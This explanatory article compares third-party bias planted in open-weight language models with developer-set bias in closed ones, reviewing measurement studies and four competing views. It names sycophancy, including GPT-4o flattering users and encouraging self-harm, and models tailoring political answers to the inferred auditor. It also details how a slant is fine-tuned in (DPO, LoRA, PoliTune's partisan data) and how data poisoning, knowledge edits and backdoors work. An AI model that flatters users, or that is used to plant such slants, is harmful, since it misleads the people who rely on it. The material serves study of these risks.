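# Bias inserted into open-weight AI models by third parties, compared with bias in closed models

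## Open weights, closed models and what counts as bias

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Some developers publish the weights, which lets anyone download the model, run it and alter it. These models are called open-weight. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. Either kind of model can be biased, meaning that its answers consistently lean towards one side. Anyone can add bias to an open-weight model by retraining it, and then distribute the altered copy. A closed model's developer holds most of the power to bias it, and outsiders can check little of how the developer uses that power.

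### What a download gives

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight when its developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into fragments), a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. With these, anyone can calculate the probability that the model gives to every possible next fragment. The paper defines a closed model as one that takes in text through an interface, processes it with a hidden procedure that may involve several models and other software, and returns text.

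The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes seven levels of access to AI models. These range from models that outsiders can't use, through chat apps, programming interfaces and paid fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), to models released with weights, data and code. Most models that people call open source fall short of the top levels because their developers release the weights without the training data. People who download these models can change them freely but may not know what text they were trained on.

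Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it for another purpose, merge it with other models, remove its safeguards, compress it so that it needs less computing power, and redistribute the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that none of this requires the developer's cooperation or knowledge. The holder can also switch off any filter that came with the model, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls trivial.

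Customers of a closed service have fewer ways to change a model's behavior. They can write prompts, often write the standing instructions that precede each conversation, and sometimes pay for fine-tuning, but the weights never leave the host. The host can also watch what customers do, repair the model and withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, returned to an earlier version of its GPT-4o model after outside evaluators found that an update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year, because nobody can recall the copies.

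### Where a slant can enter

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across billions or trillions of examples. Whatever the text over-represents or leaves out shapes the model. Developers select and filter the text, but other people wrote most of it, and some of them may have written it to influence the model. The *International AI Safety Report*, in a November 2025 update, highlighted attacks that insert as few as 250 malicious documents into the training data.

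After pre-training, a model continues text rather than answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce a second question about Germany (Timoneda 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*). Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer first trains it on requests paired with good responses; about 13,000 pairs, or even 1,000, have been enough to teach the general habit of answering requests. Next, the model writes several answers to each prompt in a large set, and people rank them using the developer's written rules and their own judgement. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score well on those predictions. In writing the rules, the developer has to decide which political questions have a right answer, whose views deserve consideration and when the model should decline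 to answer.

Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that there is no neutral model underneath a developer's post-training. Post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the pretraining text already carried the norms and omissions of its sources. On this account, removing a developer's slant does not restore a neutral original.

Later fine-tuning and weight editing (changing chosen weights by calculation) both change the weights of the finished model. System prompts and outer filters work without changing the weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that whoever runs the model places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one that asks Claude models for balance on political questions, and reports that it can make a substantial difference.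 Outer filters are separate programs that block a request before it reaches the model or change an answer before it reaches the user.

| Stage | Who controls it in an open-weight model | Who controls it in a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk text | The developer, who selects it; outside writers, who supply it | The same |
| Post-training | The developer at first; then anyone with the weights, who can add to it or undo it | The developer |
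| Later fine-tuning or editing | Anyone with the weights | The developer; customers only through a fine-tuning service, where one exists |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the copy | The developer in its own app; business customers in products they build on the service |
| Outer filters | Whoever runs the copy, who can also leave them out | The developer or a licensed host; businesses can add their own |

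The slant in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, comes from more than one of these stages. According to Lin, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite the official app's answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Part of the censorship is also in the weights, which independent groups could establish because they had access to them. Some groups fine-tuned the model on factual answers to the suppressed questions, while others edited or compressed it. They reported versions that answered such questions and kept most of their reasoning ability. Researchers can also measure the slant of a closed product, but Timoneda notes that they usually can't tell which step produced it.

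Third parties, meaning people other than the developer who change how a model behaves for others, work at different points along this line. Fine-tuners retrain or edit a released model. Repackagers compress, merge and re-upload it, so a user may receive a copy several steps removed from the original. Casper and colleagues argue that these long chains, which often cross jurisdictions, make it easier for one participant to slip in a harmful behaviour and harder to establish who is accountable. Businesses that deploy a model write its system prompt, and they can do this with closed models too. Anthropic states that customers who use Claude through its API may configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. People who shape the training text need no access to the model, so they can affect closed models as well.

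### Five kinds of bias

Each of the five kinds of bias below is a lean relative to a stated reference, which differs from kind to kind.

Political slant is a lean towards a party, an ideology or one side of a dispute. Researchers measure it against party positions, voter surveys or the same model's treatment of the opposite side. State-aligned framing means adopting one government's account of events. *Poli-Bias* (2026) measures something similar by comparing pairs of answers about international conflicts and recording which country any inconsistency favours. Favouritism towards a person or group is measured against the treatment of comparable ones, as when a model praises one company's founder but criticises rivals with the same record. An auditor can check a planted falsehood against the facts, but only after thinking to ask about it. Demographic stereotyping is present when changing only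 the race, sex or other trait of the person in a request changes the answer, or when errors fall more heavily on one group. Studies reviewed in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found racial and dialectal bias of this sort in software that detects abusive language.

A test that finds no bias of one kind is weak evidence that a model lacks the other kinds. For example, a model could treat both sides of a tax debate alike and still repeat a government ministry's account of a massacre.

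### Why politics has no agreed zero

A model with no planted falsehood gives the true answer, but political slant has no equivalent neutral baseline. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the moderate views between left and right are themselves a political position, and that saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect and held that the three could not all be achieved together. He thought neutrality of effect was plainly impossible, since educational institutions inevitably tilt the social climate. But both papers also adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees.

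There is still no agreement on what makes one model more biased than another. Fisher and colleagues include refusal among their eight ways of approximating neutrality, because refusing both sides treats them equally, even if it does little to help the user. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists refusing a political question without good reason as one of five forms of bias. A model that refused every political question would therefore do well by the first standard and badly by the second. OpenAI's test scores answers for bias from 0 to 1, and even the company's own reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, do not score zero. A US executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI out of government use, but three months later Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was still unclear how companies could comply.

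### How researchers measure slant

Most studies give the model a questionnaire written for people. The best known, the Political Compass, has 62 propositions with four possible answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and converts the answers into an economic and a social coordinate. The scoring formula is secret, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model to the results. They found that 18 propositions count towards the economic score and 43 towards the social one, with each economic item weighing more than twice as much on average. In their design, which varies the order of the options, a model that answers at random averages exactly (0, 0), and so does one that always picks the first option. A small model that doesn't understand the questions can therefore get the same score as one with moderate views.

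The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 strongly partisan survey questions to six models. When the models had no information about the asker, 70–77% of their answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. The share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked what the anonymous questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean is real under the usual prompt but do not regard it as a fixed property of the model.

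Questions that force a choice, whether yes or no or a point on a scale, also make a model pick an answer even if it would tell a real user that it holds no opinions. The researcher then records that answer as a preference. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) raises this objection to questionnaires in general.

Paired prompts let a tester measure bias without having to define a political centre. The tester requests the same task from two opposing sides, such as an essay for the Democratic health policy and one for the Republican policy, and compares the depth, engagement and evidence of the two answers. Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics and used a Claude model to grade them. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with that grader on 92% of a sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85%. The two AI graders agreed less on some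 models' answers than on others', and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports the widest gap for Meta's Llama 4, where GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one answer sounded helpful without doing the task. Equal treatment is also the wrong goal when the evidence favours one side, and Fisher and colleagues warn that it can then make weak claims seem better supported than they are.

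Open-ended answers come closest to ordinary use, but somebody has to score them. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, with five political slants for each topic, and had GPT-5 grade the replies for faults such as one-sided coverage or opinions presented as the model's own. Both OpenAI and Anthropic tested their own products with their own models as the main graders. Other studies use human raters. In one described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. This approach measures bias against the public's own sense of the political middle.

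*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write a case for, a case against and a set of neutral texts on 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where each model's neutral texts fell between its own two cases. Differences between prompts worded differently on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model, accounted for 88% of the total variation, so a single prompt is a poor guide to where a model stands. Of the remaining, systematic variation, the language of the prompt accounted for 62% and the choice of model for 12%.

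### The Swiss referendum study

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested whether models' answers to Smartvote, a questionnaire Swiss voters use to compare themselves with candidates, predict how the models decide on actual proposals. Sixty-six models answered its policy questions, such as whether Switzerland should have a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of the National Council. The models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party, much as earlier research would predict.

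Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official voters' booklet summaries of 48 federal referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026, and told them to answer Yes or No. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German summaries, which left eight models. On the questionnaire, these eight had agreed with the Social Democrats more than with the centrist party Die Mitte by 4 percentage points, but on the referenda they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points. A model's place on the questionnaire also did not predict which way it leaned on the referenda.

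The explanation Barmettler finds most productive is that models become more cautious about change when asked about a specific bill. Left-wing parties recommend Yes to reforms more often than other parties do, so a cautious model will agree with them less often without becoming right-wing. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large fit this explanation closely. Grok answered Yes to 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral to 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

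The result rests on only eight models, and the answer scale changed from four options to two at the same time as the subject matter changed. Barmettler argues that the change of scale could not reverse the direction of the lean, but concedes that its effect is hard to separate fully from that of the subject matter. A harder problem is that GPT-5.4, which matched the voters' decision on 97.9% of the referenda, may have read the results in training. Barmettler replies that remembered results would not determine which party a model sides with. But centre parties are often on the winning side, and in those cases remembered results alone would pull a model towards them. Agreement with the voters did not fall significantly on referenda held after a model's release, which suggests that memory is not the full explanation, though some of those comparisons rest on only eight referenda.

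A label such as "left-wing model" should therefore come with the name of the test used. Detecting an inserted slant is somewhat easier, because it means comparing two models on the same test. If a released model and its derivative (an altered version of it) answer the same questions in the same language and wording, most of the test's own bias affects both scores equally and cancels out when they are compared. The comparison can still mislead if the retraining also changed how readily the model declines to answer, because that change doesn't show up when the test forces a choice.

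## Four views on where the risk of bias lies

Anyone can alter an open-weight model, while only the developer of a closed model can inspect its internals. People disagree widely about what this means for bias. Some think open weights add a separate risk, because a stranger can insert a bias and pass the model on (the tampering view). Others think the greater danger comes from the companies that train models and the governments that pressure them (the developer view). A third group thinks open weights protect against bias, because outsiders can look for it and correct it (the transparency view). A fourth thinks openness hardly matters, because models learn from much the same text and end up with similar biases (the common-text view).

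### The tampering view

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the case in *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They discuss knowledge editing, which changes a chosen fact in a model and ideally leaves everything else alone. Researchers developed it to keep models up to date without retraining them. Some methods find the weights most closely associated with a fact and alter them directly. ROME, a widely used one, changes a single matrix. Others train a second network to calculate the change.

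Youssef and colleagues think four properties of these methods would attract an attacker. Public software libraries supply working code with examples, so the attacker needs little skill. Most methods need only one example for each fact, and the edit takes seconds or minutes. The model usually still gives the new answer when a user rewords the question. Its answers to unrelated questions stay largely the same, so ordinary quality tests may not detect the edit.

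The attacker then needs to get the altered model to other people. They can upload it to a sharing platform such as Hugging Face and claim that it is better at some task. Nobody, including the platform, checks that the training the uploader describes produced those weights. Youssef and colleagues imagine a model advertised as good at summarising news. It may summarise well and also carry edits that push readers towards a political view. The uploader can also choose a name close to the original's, as the makers of PoisonGPT did in a 2023 demonstration. Users who notice an odd answer will probably put it down to ordinary AI error.

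Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that a user can detect a false copy simply by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the hash of the original, though many users won't know to do this. The check helps only against a copy that pretends to be the original. A model that its uploader openly describes as improved will have a different hash whether or not it contains a planted slant.

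The argument's weakest premise is that people will use altered copies. Youssef and colleagues accept that most lay users rely on closed products such as ChatGPT, but reply that journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that one journalist's writing can reach millions of people who never used the model. They also note that an employee with access to the weights could edit a closed model. That is true, but it helps their case less than they suggest, because open and closed developers share this risk.

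Youssef and colleagues answer two other objections. The first is that editing damages models. Some single edits have made a model collapse, and long runs of edits have made models forget earlier ones. They reply that later versions of the methods largely fix this. Damage from long runs of edits also matters less to someone who wants to plant only one or two falsehoods. The second objection is that unedited models already contain biases and errors, so editing adds nothing new. They reply, more convincingly, that many detection methods look for patterns across a model's answers, and a model with one altered fact may not show any.

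It is less clear how many people could do this to a leading model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes enough expertise that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But it also notes that once somebody has made a malicious version, others can pass it on, so only one person in the chain needs the expertise. Altering and sharing models is already well established. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

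Much of the security literature on open weights is about removing safeguards, which is different from inserting bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that highly motivated people will strip a model's protections to misuse it. Jonathan Greenblatt, who heads the Anti-Defamation League, expressed a similar concern in remarks carried by Israel National News, calling the ease of getting antisemitic content from open models a critical vulnerability. In both cases, the person who manipulates the model knows what it will produce. The tampering view of bias also requires the altered model to reach someone who doesn't know it has been altered.

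### The developer view

In another ICML position paper, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) worry more about the people who originally train the models. They argue that alignment methods, which aim to make a model behave as its makers intend, serve any purpose equally well. The training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre, and whoever sets the training goals decides what the model withholds.

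They distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from manipulation, which distorts it, often without the user's knowledge. All alignment suppresses or changes some answers, so they need a test for misuse. They count an intervention as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors to the detriment of billions of users, who can neither see nor contest the decision.

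According to Ball and Hackemann, two kinds of actor, governments and developers, can bias AI models on a large scale. Governments usually don't build leading models, but they can pass laws that bind the companies that do. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". Developers can use their control over a model for their own ends, as Elon Musk did with Grok. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that third parties can also fine-tune a model towards an ideology, but set them aside because they face "significant resource constraints and limited reach".

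The developers have wide reach partly because a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, make the models that others depend on, and the cost of entry keeps competitors out. Use is also growing. Ball and Hackemann cite a six-country survey in which the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, with looking up information as the main use.

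They add that a government with a large market can influence what people read elsewhere. A company that wants to sell in China has to obey Chinese censorship law, and applying the strictest rules to all its users may be cheaper than maintaining a version for each region. This part of the argument is speculative. They cite Google as a precedent, but the search results it censored to enter China were on a separate Chinese site.

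Ball and Hackemann doubt that courts and legislation are enough to protect people in democracies. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act restrict manipulative practices, but Ball and Hackemann argue that many countries have no comparable law and that states must be able to enforce such laws on foreign models. They add that in the United States the First Amendment might to some extent protect a company that slants its own product.

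Limited reach is the stronger of their two reasons for setting fine-tuners aside. A person who alters a model has to persuade people to download it, whereas a developer can change the answers of an app that people already use. The other reason, the computing power and expertise required, is weaker. By their own estimate, post-training takes moderate to high amounts of both, which is much less than pre-training takes, and the edits that Youssef and colleagues describe take even less.

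The developer view applies to open-weight models as well as closed ones. DeepSeek, one of Ball and Hackemann's main examples of state-directed censorship, publishes its weights, so a model can carry its developer's slant whether people download it or use it through an app. Closed models are a special concern because their developers often disclose neither the data nor the methods behind their alignment, so users can't make an informed choice between them.

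### The transparency view

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) contrasts open systems, which anyone can scrutinise, with closed ones, whose inner workings only company insiders examine. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), an open letter hosted by Microsoft and signed by more than 200 companies and other organisations, makes a similar argument. The signatories wrote that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that many independent teams will find and fix more faults in an open model than one company will. Many of them sell open models or the chips and services that run them. The signatories also concede that altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse, which is a large part of the tampering view.

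Both texts are mainly about security and competition. In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the institute's director, James Landay, applies the argument to values. He argues that when a few companies control the leading models, they decide whose values go into a tool that increasingly shapes how people work and think. Developers who train mostly on their own data, in their own language and under their own assumptions may bring one culture's outlook into everyone else's daily life.

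Open weights also make it possible to test a model properly. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* describes two obstacles to research on closed models. First, providers update models, sometimes without announcing it, and eventually withdraw them, so nobody can repeat the original test. Second, a researcher can't tell whether an answer came from the model itself or from a hidden system prompt, a filter or a web search. Someone with the weights can keep a fixed copy, run it without these additions and compare it fairly with an altered version.

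Developers of open-weight models also tend to disclose more about how they built them, according to a 2024 transparency index cited in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report cautions that publishing the weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. Outsiders can also fix problems they find. The editing methods that worry Youssef and colleagues can replace a false claim with a correct one, which Zingg and colleagues estimate takes minutes, and independent groups have retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that its developer had suppressed.

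Zingg and colleagues argue that the analogy with open-source software, which makes this view attractive, fails even for models whose developers publish the weights, the data and the training code. Programmers can work out what source code does by reading it, so if enough of them read it, one should spot each fault. Nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its weights in that way. The training text is too large to search thoroughly enough, and a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Users also cannot confirm that the published text produced the published weights, because training is expensive to repeat and current methods give slightly different weights each time.

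They conclude that publishing data and weights "does not meaningfully help in detecting poisoned models". Repair is also uncertain, because fine-tuning sometimes hides a fault instead of removing it, and people who run downloaded copies may never hear about a corrected version. *OPEN-1B* (2026) offers a partial answer with a language model whose training run can be fully audited. But Zingg and colleagues judge that methods for verifying training, which have worked on models of about a billion weights, are not yet efficient enough for the leading models.

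Their objection is strongest for a backdoor that a skilled attacker designed to escape notice. A political lean in a model's everyday answers is easier to find, because anyone can look for it by asking questions. Having the weights then helps the tester know exactly which model gave the answers. Zingg and colleagues themselves say that people with a fully transparent model can run every check that users of a closed model can, and several more.

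Landay would still consider weights alone insufficient, and calls a release without training data "open distribution" rather than an open model. Without that data, researchers can observe a bias but can't study how the data shaped the model's cultural assumptions. The benefits claimed for transparency are therefore smaller for most downloadable models than for the few whose developers also publish their data.

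### The common-text view

This position seems to have no prominent advocate, but people have argued for its premises for other purposes. Ball and Hackemann report that Western models, too, censor themselves when a user writes in simplified Chinese. They attribute this to the Chinese government's heavy influence over the simplified Chinese text available for training. If they are right, the developers need not have intended any censorship, and publishing the weights would not have prevented it.

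Developers also use one model's output to train another. Zingg and colleagues mention Nemotron, a family of models from the chip company Nvidia. Its post-training data for mathematics and coding consists largely of answers written by other models. Models can pick up traits from the models they learn from, so even a fully transparent model may inherit the bias of one that nobody outside its developer has examined. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the language of a prompt mattered far more than the choice of model, which also fits this view. If shared text is the main source of bias, choosing an open model over a closed one will do little to avoid that bias.

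This view is weakest on post-training. Lin notes that different fine-tuned versions of the same base model can behave differently. Two companies could therefore start with identical text and end up with models that have opposite slants. The view also applies at most to models as developers release them, and it gives no reason to expect a deliberately altered copy to lean the same way as the original.

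### Which views can be true together

The tampering and developer views are compatible, because third parties could find it easy to slant open models and still do less harm than developers do. Youssef and colleagues describe what an attacker can do with a downloaded model, while Ball and Hackemann ask whose choices affect the most people. They disagree about which risk to prioritize, and the answer depends on how many people use altered copies.

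The developer view also fits well with the transparency view. Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their alignment methods and data, at least to independent auditors, and they want a variety of competing models. Following Fisher and colleagues, they argue that a range of models with different biases comes closer to neutrality than any single model can. Open weights would add to that variety, but they would also let more people insert bias. A government that controls much of the writing in a language can also influence models through the text they are trained on, even if it has never contacted their developers.

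The tampering and transparency views both start from the freedom to inspect and change a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from the 2025 edition of the international safety report that contains both views. It says that open weights let researchers around the world address a model's flaws, but may also perpetuate its flaws and biases because nobody can withdraw every copy. Both effects can be real, so the two views conflict only over which is larger. The strong form of the common-text view conflicts with both. A weaker form is compatible with them, because developers' own releases might have similar biases whether open or closed, while altered copies differ.

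### The points in dispute

The four views differ on seven questions. The answers need to be considered together, because a slant that is easy to plant does little harm if nobody downloads the model, and a developer's huge audience matters less if the slant is slight. It is especially easy to read too much into comparisons of measured bias, because they usually cover models as their developers released them and so can't show how often third parties alter them.

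| Question | Findings and the views they favour |
|---|---|
| How easily can an outsider insert a slant? | Cheap methods that leave other answers intact favour the tampering view. High costs or obvious damage to the model favour the developer view. |
| Do closed services keep outsiders out? | If they do, open weights carry an extra risk, as the tampering view holds. If outsiders can also slant closed models, through paid fine-tuning or planted web text, the common-text view gains. |
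| What do developers build in? | Deliberate slants, whether a company's own or a government's, favour the developer view. Similar leans that nobody intended favour the common-text view. |
| Which kind of model measures as more biased? | No consistent difference favours the common-text view. Lower bias in open models would give the transparency view some support, if other differences between the models don't explain it. |
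| Can testers find an inserted slant? | If access to the weights reveals slants that answers alone don't, the transparency view gains. If testers with the weights miss them too, the tampering view gains. |
| Can anyone remove it? | Lasting repairs favour the transparency view. A slant that survives retraining strengthens the tampering view, and the developer view as well if the developer put it there. |
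| How many people does it reach, and does it change their minds? | Wide use of altered copies, or of text written with them, favours the tampering view. If most people use a few developers' products and those products shift opinions, the developer view gains. |

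## How an outsider trains or edits a slant into an open model

The tampering view assumes that a downloaded model is easy to slant. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model on chosen answers, calculate a change to a few particular weights, or alter the model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers have tried all three methods, mostly on models with seven or eight billion weights, and each shifted the models' answers. The size of the shifts is less certain because several teams measured them with the Political Compass, and a model's position on that test can also move after it trains on mathematics problems.

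### Training on chosen answers

To fine-tune a slant into a model, the outsider supplies requests paired with the answers they want. For example, they might pair a question about whether to raise the minimum wage with an answer saying that doing so destroys jobs. The training program calculates the probability that the model currently gives to each fragment of an answer, then adjusts the weights to raise that probability slightly. A single example changes almost nothing, but after several passes through a thousand examples that favor the same side, the model tends to take that side on questions that were not in the training data.

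Preference training also uses answers that the model should avoid. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues, each example contains a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The program keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and adjusts the copy in training to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P/P₀) − log(R/R₀)])

P and R are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and P₀ and R₀ are the probabilities from the frozen copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. At the start the two copies are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the bracket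 grows to 4.6. With β at 0.1, the loss then falls to 0.49.

DPO does without the second model that predicts people's rankings, so one person with a file of examples can use it.

### The LoRA adapter

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computing time. Training a LoRA adapter takes much less of both because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small addition to some of the matrices.

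Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, contains matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million entries each. A rank-16 adapter for one of these consists of two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, with 65,536 entries each. Training therefore adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original count. Multiplying the thin matrices gives a full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which the fine-tuner can add to the original. The added matrix can change the output in only 16 independent directions, but that seems to be enough to produce a consistent political lean.

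Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, used LoRA and DPO to push the open-weight models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to the left and to the right. They took right-leaning posts from Truth Social, a social network with a conservative audience, and left-leaning posts from political forums on Reddit. The larger Llama 3 70B graded each post from 0 to 3 for how clearly it expressed the intended ideology, and they discarded the posts that didn't express it clearly enough. For each remaining post, the same model wrote an instruction that the post could answer. This gave them 9,000 right-leaning examples and 11,000 left-leaning ones.

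For DPO, Llama 3 70B also wrote a new pair of answers to each instruction, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The right-leaning set had 2,800 examples and the left-leaning set had 2,300. In one right-leaning example, the assistant is asked how it makes sure its sources are credible. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected answer relies on outlets such as the New York Times, the Washington Post and the BBC.

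During training, Agiza and colleagues repeatedly asked the models for their political ideology and their opinions of the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). Llama 3 8B's scores moved close to 20 after right-leaning training and towards 0 after left-leaning training, and its position on the Political Compass moved in the same directions. The results appear as charts, which show the direction of the shifts more clearly than their size. The test was also narrow, since one of the five published prompts is a duplicate.

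Training on unstructured political posts was much less effective at shifting the model's political slant than training on posts with instructions added. Even with instructions, the answers were often careless. One answer from a version of Llama agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, on the grounds that unemployment is a sign of a bad economy. The fine-tuners also used DPO on answers generated by Llama 3 70B, a free model, so they did not have to write any propaganda themselves. The resulting answers were argued in organised paragraphs.

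All this training ran on a single graphics processor of a kind that cloud companies rent by the hour. The limited resources that Ball and Hackemann cite would stop few people from doing such training on a model of this size.

### From one topic to others

Someone who wants to slant a model may not need to train it on every topic. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, tested whether a slant on one topic spreads to others. They had GPT-4 expand survey questions from the Pew Research Center into about 6,000 questions on six topics, then write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. In each run, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B or GPT-3.5 on up to about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic, after removing questions that touched on the other five. GPT-3.5 is a closed model, so they trained it through OpenAI's fine-tuning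 service.

The models then answered questions on all six topics, and GPT-4 labelled each answer left, neutral or right. A model's score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 to +1. The table shows scores before training and after two of the right-leaning courses, calculated from the shares that Chen, He and colleagues published.

| Topic of the test questions | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after immigration answers | Llama 2 7B after race answers | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after immigration answers | GPT-3.5 after race answers |
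|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.39 | −0.11 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.66 | −0.18 | +0.68 | −0.78 | +0.62 | +0.84 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | −0.08 | +0.12 | −0.85 | +0.40 | +0.45 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | +0.88 | +0.09 | −0.29 | +0.87 | +0.78 |
| Race | −0.83 | −0.19 | +0.51 | −0.82 | +0.53 | +0.69 |
| Science | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.16 | −0.52 | +0.16 | +0.35 |

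GPT-3.5 leaned right on every topic after training on right-leaning answers about either race or immigration. Llama 2 was less consistent. Training on the race answers moved it to the right on all six topics, but training on the immigration answers left it leaning left on most of the others. On guns it moved further left, from −0.06 to −0.25. The paper opens with a diagram in which right-leaning answers about immigration make a model lean right on guns, which happened in GPT-3.5 but not in Llama 2.

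The low scores on gender and science are partly due to the grader, GPT-4. It wrote the right-leaning training answers, but when it later graded them, it labelled only 43% of the gender answers and 35% of the science answers as right-leaning. So a model that copied the training answers perfectly would have scored only about +0.34 on either topic. GPT-4 did well on clearer cases, and its labels agreed substantially with those of three human annotators.

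The test also encouraged the models to take sides, because the published prompt for generating answers called for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology" and states a position clearly. Someone who asks one of these models a plain question might see a weaker lean.

To check whether the models had merely picked up phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan, Chen, He and colleagues gave the trained models the Political Compass test and had a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet, label the answers. Right-leaning training had moved GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89, depending on the topic, but Llama 2 by only 0.03 to 0.34. Left-leaning training had moved Llama 2 more, by 0.52 to 0.71. The smallest rightward shift was in the version of Llama 2 trained on race, which had leaned right on every topic in the table, so a rightward slant can spread widely across one set of questions and hardly show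 on another.

Small amounts of data also had an effect. Training Llama 2 on only 100 left-leaning answers about gender brought its scores on the economy and race close to −1 and its score on immigration down to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning answers moved it clearly to the right on the economy and race but made almost no difference on immigration. In another test, 1,000 slanted answers still shifted the model substantially when they made up about 2% of a general training set. Someone who fine-tunes a model on data from elsewhere may therefore give it a slant that somebody else put in the data.

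Chen, He and colleagues also suggest that larger models are easier to slant. Of the four models they compared, GPT-3.5 shifted most, but these models differ in much more than size. Llama 2 13B, the closest match to Llama 2 7B, shifted less than the smaller model. The team attributes this to the 13B model's stronger initial lean to the left.

Llama 2 came out in 2023, and the leading open-weight models of late 2026 are far larger. The procedure doesn't depend on using an old model, but the figures may not hold for newer ones. The newest model in the fine-tuning experiments covered here is Gemma 3 4B, which Google released in 2025. Fine-tuning it on political data also moved its position on the Political Compass, but the same experiment raised doubts about that test.

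### Editing a single fact

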